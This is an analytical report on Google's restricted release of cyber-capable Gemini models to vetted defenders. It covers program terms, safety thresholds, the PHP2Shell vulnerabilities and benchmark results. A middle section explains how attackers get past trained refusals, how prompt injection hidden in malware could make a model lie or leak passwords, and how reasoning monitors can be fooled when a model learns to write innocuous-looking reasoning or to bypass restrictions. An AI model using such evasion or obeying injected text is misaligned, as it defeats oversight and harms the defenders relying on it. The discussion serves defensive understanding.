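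The Chrome figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. A ratio of 2.6 could mean 26 correct patches against 10 or 260 against 100, and Google gave neither the counts nor the names of the other models. It also did not explain how it scored refusals. In July, some rivals had refused Google's Chrome test altogether because of their guardrails. If refusals counted as failures in September, part of the difference came from guardrails rather than skill. That matters a good deal for judging which model is the most capable, but it may hardly matter to a defender choosing a tool, because a refusal leaves the vulnerability in place just as a bad patch does.

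Wiz, a cloud security company, tested what share of a set of known vulnerabilities each model could find (its recall). It reported that Google's model had better recall than other leading models, at between 2.3 and 5.2 times lower cost. Wiz knows how to test security software, but it is not independent of Google, which bought it earlier in the year for $32 billion (Plumb, 2026, *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*).

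Google's cloud vulnerability team said it had used the model to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, where such research usually takes months. Doug Turner, Chrome's engineering director, described another discovery, a vulnerability that had been in the browser for 13 years. He also used the term "vulnerability apocalypse" for a sudden jump in the number of vulnerabilities that people were reporting to Chrome as generative AI made them easier to find. His remark suggests why Google emphasized patching so heavily, since a team that already has more reports than it can handle gains little from a tool that only produces more of them.

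Google said that it had "prioritized" fixing vulnerabilities over offensive abilities such as exploitation. This is a plausible account of the training, but the July exploit showed that the model was still not safe to give to just anyone. Google's decision to limit the permissive version to Fairwind suggests that the company agreed.

### Who takes part

Flynn named three groups that would get access first. Governments and national cyber agencies would use it to protect public networks and services for citizens, and operators of critical infrastructure would use it to protect healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance. The third group was core technology platforms, companies whose software so many others build on that one patch can protect millions of users. The headline of Constantin's (2026) report for The Next Web, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited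 to governments*, is misleading on this point because private companies were eligible from the first day.

Including technology platforms makes sense given the booking program. Two thousand clinics with early access to a cyber model could each find the same vulnerability, but they would still need the company that wrote the software to patch it. With access to the model, that company could patch the vulnerability for all of them.

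Google counted more than 650 participating partners worldwide at launch, which made Fairwind much larger than Glasswing, which had grown to about 200 members in June. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Google DeepMind states that "a set of" Fairwind's partners get exclusive access to the cyber models, which implies that others do not. The figure of 650 therefore counts members of the program, and Google did not say how many of them were running 3.8 Flash Cyber in September.

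SiliconANGLE named three of the partners: the data company Snowflake, the security firm CrowdStrike, and Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software. CrowdStrike had also been a launch partner in Glasswing. A firm in both programs can compare rival models on the same code, but adding the two membership totals would count it twice and overstate how many defenders had help.

*Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) quotes three other companies praising CodeMender in July, before Fairwind existed. Robinhood's head of security operations said that the tool had "consistently identified critical vulnerabilities" that the company's other AI tools missed. An engineer at Palo Alto Networks called it fast and comprehensive. Salesforce's security chief said that it shortened the path from a confirmed vulnerability to a tested fix. All three were commenting on the CodeMender preview,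 which used public models. Google selected the comments for a product announcement, and none of them includes figures. They are some evidence that the harness is useful, but they don't show what the restricted model adds.

### The conditions

Only organizations can join the program, and they apply through the team that manages their Google Cloud account. An organization that is not yet a customer has to become one first. Google then checks the applicant's security history and its record of ethical operations. A company that had left customer data exposed for years might fail this check, as might one that had sold spyware.

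Partners may use the models for certain dual-use tasks, provided that the purpose is defense or academic research. Google DeepMind gives three examples:

- authorized threat simulation, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission to see whether the defenses hold
- reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates without its original code
- malware analysis, the study of hostile software to learn what it does and how to stop it

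An attacker also does the first two of these, and might study malware to improve it. The condition therefore depends on authorization and purpose, which a model cannot easily check. Google's checks on people and organizations have to guard against misuse, as guardrails do in a public model.

At each partner, only employees on the internal cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing (authorized attack) teams may use the cyber model. Each person needs an individual login with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key or a passkey. An attacker can trick a user into typing a texted code into a fake website, but a security key or passkey responds only to the genuine site. The requirement is sensible because a criminal who stole a partner's login would get the permissive model without passing a background check.

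The partner must track which employees have access and what they do with it. It may not share access with anyone else, redistribute it or sell it.

These last conditions are reasonable as protection against misuse, but they favor large organizations. A rural clinic that hires an outside firm for its security has no internal team to give access to, and the firm could not lend it the model. Google's published conditions also leave unclear whether a security company that is a partner may run the cyber model on a customer's code as part of a paid service, or whether that counts as selling access. Google offered smaller defenders CodeMender with public models, and its charitable arm had put $36 million into 35 university-style "cyber clinics" that give free help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. This funding is useful, but it pays for help from people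 rather than early access to a model.

### What happens to a partner's code

CodeMender's client sends Google fragments of the customer's code rather than the whole codebase, along with details of vulnerabilities, proposed patches and the results of commands. Google stores this session data for up to seven days so that a long scan can resume after an interruption, and then deletes it. The customer can delete it sooner. Google Cloud says that its engineers cannot read the data and that it never trains its models on customers' code.

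Gerstenhaber and Viernickel had promised "zero retention of source code data" in July, but the more exact documentation allows Google to keep code fragments in encrypted storage for those seven days. Most customers will find this acceptable.

These terms cover CodeMender as Google Cloud sells it. The documentation lists only public models as supported, so a Fairwind partner would need to check its own agreement to see whether the seven-day limit also covers the cyber model. A provider that deletes all customer data within a week, and whose staff cannot read it before then, protects its customers' secrets well but has little to investigate if one of them turns out to be dishonest. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps such data to watch for misuse.

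### An invented applicant

This example applies Google's rules to an invented network of nine hospitals in one region. The network has a security team of fourteen people and a separate group of programmers, who maintain the website where patients see their test results. All the numbers are invented too.

The network already stores its files with Google Cloud, so its head of security writes to the account team there. Healthcare is one of the kinds of critical infrastructure Google put first, which helps. Google looks into the network's history and finds a data theft from three years ago, which the hospitals reported promptly and cleaned up. Google decides whether this counts against the network. It promises eligible applicants an answer as soon as it can, but sets no deadline. The network hears after four weeks that it may join.

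The hospital network signs the terms and chooses eight of the fourteen for access. Those eight receive security keys, and the network starts logging who uses the model and for what. The company that monitors the hospitals' computers overnight also asks for a login, but the head of security has to refuse because the company's staff are contractors. The programmers don't get access either, because they aren't on a security team.

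One of the eight installs the CodeMender client on a test machine and copies the website's code onto it. She fills the test database with invented patients, because the client sends the results of commands to Google's servers and those results might include real records. CodeMender reports 40 possible vulnerabilities. It builds the website in the sandbox, attacks it, and exploits 11 of them. The other 29 have not been cleared and go on a list for later, though two look worrying enough for her to examine by hand.

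CodeMender writes patches for the 11 flaws. The security team passes them to the programmers, who can read changes to their own code without access to the model. They approve nine. The other two would have cut the link to the laboratory's computer. The automated checks missed this because no test covered the link. A programmer rewrites both patches in an afternoon. In July, TechRepublic had recommended an isolated environment, human review, tests for broken features and a way to undo faulty patches.

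Seven hospitals install the patches that night, but two wait for a maintenance weekend nearly three weeks away. An attacker with an equally good model could still get into those two, and Fairwind doesn't help them schedule the maintenance sooner.

The team also suspects that a scanner from an outside manufacturer accepts commands from anyone on the network. Fairwind permits reverse engineering for defense, so the team can use the model to study the scanner's software if the hospitals' contract with the manufacturer allows it. They find the vulnerability but cannot patch it, so they report it to the manufacturer and move the scanner to a separate part of the network in the meantime. The manufacturer could also apply to Fairwind. Approving the manufacturer would probably do more good than approving the hospitals, since it would protect every hospital that owns the scanner.

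### What Google does not publish

Google's launch announcement displayed the logos of some partner companies, but Google has not published a full list of the 650 or said which governments take part. There are good reasons to withhold this information. A national cyber agency may not want its adversaries to know what tools it uses, and a full list would show thieves where they could try to steal a permissive hacking model. But the public cannot judge whether Google chose the defenders who matter most, because outsiders cannot tell, for instance, how many of the 650 are hospitals or power companies and how many are large technology firms that could have managed without help.

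Google does not report how many organizations it has turned down or why, and Agentpedia noted at launch that Google had published no admission criteria. Applicants can infer from the three priority groups and the background checks what Google looks for, but not what standard they must meet. Participants must be Google Cloud customers, so Google also has a commercial interest in whom it admits. There is no evidence that it has favored big customers, but publishing its criteria and some figures on refusals would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

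The largest gap concerns breaches of the terms. If one of the hospital network's eight approved employees used the cyber model to write an exploit against a former employer, the network's log should record the session, and a careful manager might notice it. Google requires the log but does not publish whether it ever inspects one, how else it would learn of the misuse, or whether a partner must report it. It also does not say what the consequences would be, which could range from a warning to the loss of access for all eight employees. A partner that discovers a breach has some reason not to report it if it thinks it might lose access to the model as a result.

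## 30 September to 13 October 2026: Gemini 4 Argon goes to defenders first

On 30 September, four weeks after launching Fairwind, Google announced a much more capable model than the ones the program had started with. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that was "rolling out soon". Cybersecurity defenders got it first, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. On 13 October, after thirteen days of restricted release, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a second Kavukcuoglu post. Google did the same with Carbon later that month, again after thirteen days.

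### From a few testers to paying customers

In early September, Google put the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash on sale the same day it offered defenders the cyber version. But it held back all of Argon from the public for thirteen days, so people who wanted it for ordinary work also had to wait. During that time, Google's approach was closer to Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview than to OpenAI's Trusted Access.

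Gemini 4 Argon went first to a very limited group of testers who concentrated on cyber defense, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Google would extend access to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, an expensive consumer plan, once it was convinced that Argon was robust enough. That condition didn't depend on whether the defenders had found or patched anything, so the thirteen days were at least partly a test period for Google's own benefit. Security specialists make good testers because they know what an attacker would try. But a hospital planning its patching around early access would have needed an end date, and Google had only said "soon".

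The outside benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also had access and published its results on the day of the announcement. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model a score of 53 on the firm's index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is 12 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class. The index does not measure hacking, but a jump of that size helps to explain why Google was more cautious with Argon than with the ordinary 3.8 Flash.

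*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the 13 October post, gives the terms of general release. Developers and businesses could use Argon through Google's programming interface for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, introductory prices that were to double after 30 November. Even the full prices are less than a sixth of what Glasswing members paid for Mythos Preview. Google titled its page "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but consumers needed a paid subscription. The cheaper Google AI Pro plan was enough for the Gemini app and for AI Mode in Search (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*).

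Google also published some evidence of what Argon could do with large codebases. The Chrome team used it to separate the browser's core handling of web pages from an old folder of about 6 million lines, and finished months of work in weeks. Google engineers who used Argon in the company's coding tool, Antigravity, submitted over 35 percent more code written with AI agents and rolled back nearly a third fewer changes. A rollback withdraws a change that has caused trouble, so the drop in rollbacks matters for patching. These are Google's measurements of its own staff, who may have changed their working habits in other ways at the same time.

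Fairwind remained useful after the 13 October release because vetted defenders could still get a cyber model with looser guardrails through it. Google said on 13 October that it was adding hundreds of partners to the program.

### The safeguards and their gaps

Google can check the background of a Fairwind applicant, but it knows very little about someone who buys a subscription. It described its safeguards for the public model in Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The main ones, which Carbon also has, are training the model to refuse, real-time defenses against misuse, resistance to prompt injection, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

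**Trained refusals.** During training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests. If a stranger asks for a working exploit against the dental clinics' booking program, the model should refuse. This works best when the request itself reveals the harm. An attacker can instead claim to work for the booking company, divide the job into small questions that a student might ask, or use a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its training. The training can also fail by making the model refuse the booking company's own programmer.

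**Real-time defenses.** Google adds checks that run while the model is in use, so a filter may still catch a request that gets past the model's training. This is difficult because honest users vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a million people ask for help with security code, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly stops 1 percent of everyone else would stop 95 attackers and 9,999 honest users. Fewer than 1 percent of the people stopped would be attackers. Google could loosen the filter so that it wrongly stopped only 0.1 percent of honest users, but if it then caught only 70 percent of attackers, 30 would get through instead of five.

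Many of the honest users blocked by the filters would be defenders, which is one reason to run a program like Fairwind alongside them. Google's safety report lists Fairwind under "Trusted Access", in the same chapter as the guardrails, which suggests that the company sees vetting and guardrails as parts of one system. Filters can also miss an attack spread over several accounts, so the system includes monitoring after launch and action against accounts. By the time Google closes an account, though, its owner may already have what they wanted.

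**Resistance to prompt injection.** In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. A hospital might ask Argon to examine a suspicious program in which an attacker has left a comment instructing the model to report that the program is harmless, or to send a password file to an outside address. A filter that looks for dishonest users would not stop this, because the hospital is honest. Defenders face this danger more than most customers do, because when they analyze malware they give the model text that criminals wrote.

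Google trains its models to ignore such instructions and checks their inputs and outputs. It also limits what the surrounding system lets a model do. These limits still work when the other defenses fail. A model that cannot send files outside the hospital cannot leak the passwords, whatever instructions the comment contains. Google DeepMind (2025) conceded that "no model is completely immune" and said it aimed to make attacks harder and costlier. Persistence favors the attacker, because a trick that works on average once in a thousand tries has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in a thousand tries, and a program can make that many in an afternoon.

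**Monitoring of reasoning.** Models like Argon write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a monitor can check those steps for signs of trouble. This can expose a harmful plan whose individual actions look innocent. It can also show when the model itself is about to do something nobody asked for, such as bypassing a restriction to finish a task. Google's report covers monitoring and prevention under "AI Control", the field's term for measures meant to work even if a model's training has failed.

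The main weakness is that a model's written reasoning may be an incomplete record of how it reaches its answer. A model can take a harmful step without writing down why. If developers penalize a model in training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior. The monitor also has to read the steps before the model acts, because afterward it can only report the damage.

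These safeguards overlap, but they may fail against the same attacks. An attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking questions avoids the trained refusal and may also avoid the filter and the monitor, so multiplying the four failure rates could understate the risk that all four fail. Google tested the cybersecurity guardrails in two ways. Coverage tests check whether they respond across the range of harmful requests, and adversarial robustness tests measure how well they withstand deliberate attempts to break them. A model that does well on coverage could still do badly on robustness.

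### The cyber threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) bases the protection a model needs on how dangerous the model would be without any. Its main concept is the critical capability level. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. The cyber level concerns models that could help someone develop, prepare or carry out a cyberattack.

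Google normally assesses a new model before first releasing it outside the company. It runs "early warning evaluations", which test the model against particular attack scenarios, and tries to give it the tools and computing time that a real attacker might add. Google also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, because the next version might cross the critical level before the full assessment is run again.

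When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works with internal and outside experts to estimate how close the model is to the critical level, then draws up a response plan, which will usually involve more safeguards. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also means that Google can change a threshold after its own model has reached it.

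A model that reaches the critical level may still go on general release if Google meets two conditions. Google must judge that the model's guardrails have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. It must also adequately protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without Google's filters. The Framework also sets a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

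Two provisions relevant to staged release let Google consider how widely it will deploy the model and what other public models can already do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If rivals sell an equally capable model with weak guardrails, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning is fair for a single company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

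The second provision lets Google skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to "a small number of trusted testers", if its internal governance body accepts the risk. This exception could cover the first days of a restricted release, when only a handful of defenders have access. It would be much harder to justify for the whole of Fairwind, which has hundreds of partners.

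Before Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Argon is much stronger in general, so it very probably reached the alert threshold too. That alone would not put it at the critical level, which requires the abilities that Google identified in its attack scenarios. Google assessed Argon against that level separately, and its cyber assessment included independent external testing. It also tested Argon's guardrails against cyber misuse, as one would expect for a model at or near the critical level.

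Google admits that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When it says a model is below the critical level, that is therefore a judgment by the company that wants to sell the model. It may well be right, and outside testers make it more credible, but Google still chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

### PHP2Shell

By the time Argon was generally released, Google's subsidiary Wiz was using it in an initiative called "Scan for Good". According to one account, Wiz and Argon also found two of the year's most serious vulnerabilities on 19 August. Both were in PHP, a server programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, including many built with WordPress and Drupal. Researchers called the pair PHP2Shell.

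More people share the credit than that account suggests, since The Hacker News names researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI as the finders. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, but "frontier AI" could mean Argon, one of OpenAI's own models, or both. The August date is plausible, since a Google subsidiary could easily have had Argon six weeks before the announcement. But the date and Argon's part in the discovery remain unconfirmed, so it would be unwise to count PHP2Shell as a proven success for Google's model.

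The vulnerabilities let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. They were in PHP itself, so a website could be open to attack even if its owner's code had no flaws. Both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Wiz wrote that 70 percent of the internet was affected, in a post quoted in Alspach's *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Wiz probably meant 70 percent of websites, which is the figure in Constantin's headline.

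The dates of disclosure and patching are much better established than the date of discovery. Disclosure was planned for 22 October, but details of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and PHP released its patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the patches, on 17 October. That was three days before the leak, so either details had got out earlier or someone else had found the same flaws.

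If the August date is right, 63 days passed between discovery and patch, nearly five times as long as Argon's restricted release. Google put Argon on general release eight days before PHP published its patches. During those eight days, any subscriber could have asked Argon to look for vulnerabilities in PHP's public code, and its guardrails would have been the only safeguard. There is no evidence that an attacker did so. The security firm watchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws but did not establish how many organizations had been compromised or who the attackers were, so it is unclear whether they used AI at all.

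*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) traces the worldwide rush to install the patches. Many operators spent the first day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package, and how to tell whether it had installed. An accurate list of their software would have saved them much of that time.

Even website owners who had installed the October update within the hour had to update again four weeks later. On 19 November, Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported another set of critical fixes, one of which dealt with an incomplete patch for PHP2Shell.

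## 28 October 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon is announced without a general release date

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon fifteen days after releasing Gemini 4 Argon, a weaker model, to the public. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that Carbon would go to "a subset of cyber defenders" that week. Google would then gradually extend access to more trusted partners through the Fairwind Program. Developers, businesses and consumers would get the model "as soon as possible".

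Google wanted to gather feedback and improve the guardrails before the wider release, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Defenders could report harmless requests that a filter had blocked and wording that led the model to produce a working exploit.

Varun Mohan, who runs Google's coding tool Antigravity, wrote on X that access would expand through Fairwind before Carbon reached Antigravity's customers, citing the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. Google's staff already had Carbon in Antigravity, and Mohan wrote that they used it "to solve their hardest tasks".

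Press reports differ on how the first recipients were related to Fairwind. Franzen placed them inside the program, as did *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a release to defenders first and then to additional partners through Fairwind, so the first group may have been outside the program. Google most likely began with a few existing Fairwind partners, since it had already checked their backgrounds.

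The reports also differ on when access began. On the day of the announcement, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that Carbon would arrive later that week. A day later, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google had already released it to a small group. The announcement was on a Wednesday, and Google's two posts were thirteen days apart, so a defender who received the model that Friday had it for eleven days before general release.

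### What Google left open

Google gave no date for general release and no schedule for its separate products. It also did not say which countries Carbon would be available in, so a European hospital could not tell whether it would get the model at the same time as an American hospital.

This also made planning difficult for ordinary customers, who did not know when they could buy Carbon. Google announced the same introductory prices for Carbon as for Argon, and the same later increase, but this time it did not say when the introductory period would end.

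There is a good argument for not naming a date. If Google had promised one and testers had found a serious hole in Carbon's guardrails just before it, the company would have had to break its promise or release a model it knew to be unsafe. But, as with Argon, the open date gives defenders no deadline to plan their patching around.

Google could have published a condition for release instead of a date. For instance, it could have promised to release Carbon once the guardrails stopped 99 percent of a set of harmful hacking requests, even when skilled testers tried to get around them, while refusing no more than 2 percent of honest requests. These figures are invented, but such a condition would have left the date flexible while giving outsiders something to check. Google said only that it would gather feedback and refine the guardrails, without saying what result would be good enough. A release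 after thirteen days could therefore mean that the guardrails had passed a hard test or that Google had decided to stop waiting.

Google also did not name the first recipients, say how many there were, or explain how it chose them. Fairwind's published rules cover admission to the program, but admission did not guarantee early access to Carbon. If Google had started with 50 of the 650 partners it counted in September, the other 600 would have had to wait. The hypothetical network of nine hospitals could have passed every check, issued its security keys, and still received Carbon no earlier than an ordinary subscriber.

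### Who is known to have had Carbon

The users identified in public are mostly Google's own staff:

| User | What they did with Carbon | Connection to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome team | Generated patches | Part of Google |
| Wiz | Tested it at finding weaknesses in websites | Owned by Google |
| Staff using Antigravity | Worked on difficult internal tasks | Employed by Google |
| Artificial Analysis | Measured its general ability | Outside benchmarking firm |
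| Sam Witteveen | Reviewed it on video | Outside reviewer |

Chrome's team and Wiz are defenders in the ordinary sense, and their work protects many people. But they are not independent sources on how well the restricted release served anyone outside Google. No outside defender appears to have said publicly during those thirteen days that it had access to Carbon.

Membership in Fairwind does not show that an organization had Carbon. This applies both to partners named in September, such as CrowdStrike, and to the total of more than 650 that Flynn published eight weeks before Carbon was announced.

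The last two users in the table were not defenders. Artificial Analysis published its score on the day of the announcement, before any customer could use the model. Witteveen, who works with the news site VentureBeat, received access before general release, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026). Constantin's headline that "only cyber defenders get it" was therefore slightly too strong. Neither the benchmarking firm nor the reviewer needed a head start on attackers, though giving them access added very little risk.

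How much Google could learn from its first users also depends on what data it keeps. The German site KIberblick reported that Google offers Fairwind partners zero data retention when they use a model directly, rather than through CodeMender. A hospital would welcome that, since its requests might reveal unpatched vulnerabilities. But Google could not review those sessions later to find legitimate requests that its guardrails had refused. It would have to rely on what it measured at the time and what the partners chose to report.

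### Google runs Fairwind and the government runs the tests

Fairwind is a Google program, not a government one. When Flynn launched it in September, he called it "our Fairwind Program, a limited access program for governments and trusted partners". Governments can join as partners, but Google DeepMind decides who gets in and on what terms.

Kavukcuoglu said that Google was separately taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. His statement could refer to either the CAISI agreement that NIST announced in May or the White House's August framework.

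The June executive order rules out any requirement that Google wait for government testing to finish before releasing Carbon, and Google could have released the model whatever the testers found. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article by The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted staff, suggests otherwise when it says that access was limited to Fairwind's defenders "pending guardrail work and voluntary U.S. government testing". It also describes Google's approach as "tiered access and government review", as if these were two parts of one system. The two were easy to confuse because Google mentioned both the tests and Fairwind when it explained its cautious release. The article correctly says that Google itself decides who may use the model.

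A hospital that wants access to Carbon applies to Google, and it cannot appeal to the Commerce Department if Google turns it down. If Google admits the hospital, that does not mean the government has approved it or declared Carbon safe. A government could also deal with Carbon as both an evaluator and a user. CAISI's evaluators might try to measure how much the model would help an attacker, while a national cyber agency in Fairwind used it to search public networks for vulnerabilities. Google could learn something from both, but testing the model and protecting networks would remain separate tasks.

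The two arrangements could still overlap, because the executive order lets a developer work with the government to choose the trusted partners who receive a model early. If Google had done this with Carbon, officials would have had a say in who received the model first, even though Fairwind remained Google's program. There is no sign that officials were involved in that choice.

No result from the government's tests of Carbon appears to be public, which is unsurprising because officials had told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. Google's statement shows only that the company was taking part, not what the evaluators tested, whether they had a version without guardrails, or whether they finished before the first defenders received the model. The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. If Google used the August framework and allowed the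 full period, the evaluators would have received Carbon on or before 28 September, two days before Google announced Argon. If they received it later, they had less time with it or were still testing while defenders used it.

### Safety, publicity and first place

Carbon was considerably better than Argon at turning vulnerabilities into exploits, which gave Google good reason to worry about misuse. *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits* (O'Shei, 2026) gives this dual-use ability as the reason for the restricted release.

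Google had given a similar reason in July for restricting Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, when Popa and Flynn said they had taken "an intentional approach" because of the technology's dual-use nature (Quartz, 2026). Google also kept a version with fewer guardrails exclusive to Fairwind after it put Carbon on general release. It would have had less reason to do so if the restriction had been only a way of attracting attention. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because an exclusive version may also attract customers to Google Cloud.

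A company worried about misuse might first release a model to a small group of experts so that it can find and fix faults in its guardrails before general release. It might also want to give defenders enough time to patch their systems before attackers get an equally good model. The reasons Google gave on 28 October fit the first aim better. Google promised to act on feedback and improve the guardrails, but it did not promise defenders a minimum period of early access or tie general release to the number of patches they had installed. Fairwind's own page does promise defenders "an early advantage", so Google probably had both aims.

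The announcement was also good advertising for Google's security business. In a September post, Flynn had described Fairwind's members as "a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies, and cybersecurity partners" and recommended CodeMender and another security product to customers outside the program. Quartz relayed CNBC's view that the July cyber model put Google in a position to narrow Anthropic's lead in automated code defense, which Anthropic had held with Mythos. Google announced a price for Carbon even though ordinary customers could not buy it. O’Shei took the low price as a sign that Google wants customers to run Carbon continuously over large codebases.

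It is clear enough that Google wanted to sell Carbon, but there is less evidence that it restricted the model for that purpose. Waiting cost Google thirteen days of revenue, and it could have advertised the same abilities while selling the model immediately, as it had done in September with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The early announcement gave Google a claim to first place on a new version of Artificial Analysis's index, published the same day. Carbon scored 59, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. "Carbon illustrates the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward," Kavukcuoglu wrote. Google had also run its three main outside cybersecurity tests without guardrails, so it could publish Carbon's best results while still working on filters that might block some of the same tasks for paying customers.

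On 9 November, one day before customers could buy Carbon, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Carbon at the top of the index. If Google had waited until general release to announce Carbon, it could not have called it the world's best model on that measure. Google therefore benefited from announcing early, but this doesn't show that it did so for that reason, and there is no evidence that it knew when Anthropic's model would arrive. Google had also announced Argon thirteen days before general release, when Argon had only tied with GPT-6 Astra on the index, so it evidently did not need a clear lead to announce a model early.

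## What the tests of Gemini 4 Carbon measured

When Google announced Carbon, it published the model's scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks: SEC-bench Pro for finding vulnerabilities, ExploitGym for exploiting them, and CWE-bench for patching them. Outsiders wrote the benchmarks, but Google ran them itself and did so without guardrails, as Constantin reported. Google DeepMind compared Carbon with four other models and left a dash where it had no score:

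| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | – | – |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% | – |
| CWE-bench | 100 | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |

Carbon came first on all three benchmarks, but only its lead on ExploitGym is large. It beat GPT-6 Astra by about 111 tasks on ExploitGym, about ten on SEC-bench Pro and three on CWE-bench. Each benchmark covers a sample of the vulnerabilities a model might meet, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way for ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, and about nine for CWE-bench. A different hundred patching tasks of the same kind could easily have put Astra or Opus 5.5 ahead.

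The comparison also leaves out restricted models from Google's rivals, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A hospital that already had access to one of those models could not tell from these scores whether Carbon was better.

### SEC-bench Pro: finding a vulnerability

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 344 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Of these, 103 were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine; 104 were in SpiderMonkey, its counterpart in Firefox; and 137 were in the kernel, or core, of Linux. Each of the three programs has millions of lines of code.

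For each task, an AI agent gets the old source code that still contains the vulnerability. The instructions give the part of the code to examine, the type of vulnerability and the kind of error to expect, but not the cause of the problem or the input that originally triggered it. The agent has 90 minutes to write its own input that triggers the vulnerability. It may not use fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one causes an error.

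SEC-bench Pro's tasks are easier than a security team's usual work. With the dental clinics' booking program, a programmer given the equivalent task would be told that the code for patient records lacks a permission check, and asked for a request that proves it. Without that hint, she would have to search the whole program, not knowing whether it contained a vulnerability. Every SEC-bench Pro task contains one, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model raises a false alarm about sound code. Carbon's score of 88.2 percent therefore does not mean that it would find 88 percent of the vulnerabilities in a hospital's software.

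A program can crash for the wrong reason, so to judge success the researchers run each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the program. A language model then judges from the results whether the input triggered the right vulnerability. When people checked its verdicts, 99.1 percent of the successes it credited were genuine, and it had credited 97.2 percent of all genuine successes.

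Simpler rules for counting successes were much less accurate. GPT-5.5 made V8 crash in 58 tasks, but only 49 of those crashes came from the right vulnerability. CyberGym, the benchmark on which Google compared its cyber model with rivals in September, requires a crash before the patch and none after it. On SEC-bench Pro, that rule would have rejected 204 of the 464 genuine successes, and the strongest models would have lost the most successes.

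GPT-5.5 did best of the six models that Lee and colleagues tested, solving 201 of the 344 tasks, or 58 percent. It solved 77 percent of the Linux tasks but fewer than half of those in either browser. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 tasks and ran out of time on 208. It solved 78 percent of the tasks it finished, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.5, so a longer time limit might have changed the order. Google's table gives no time limit for Carbon. Carbon's score also does not match a whole number of the 344 tasks, since 303 would be 88.1 percent and 304 would be 88.4. Google must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

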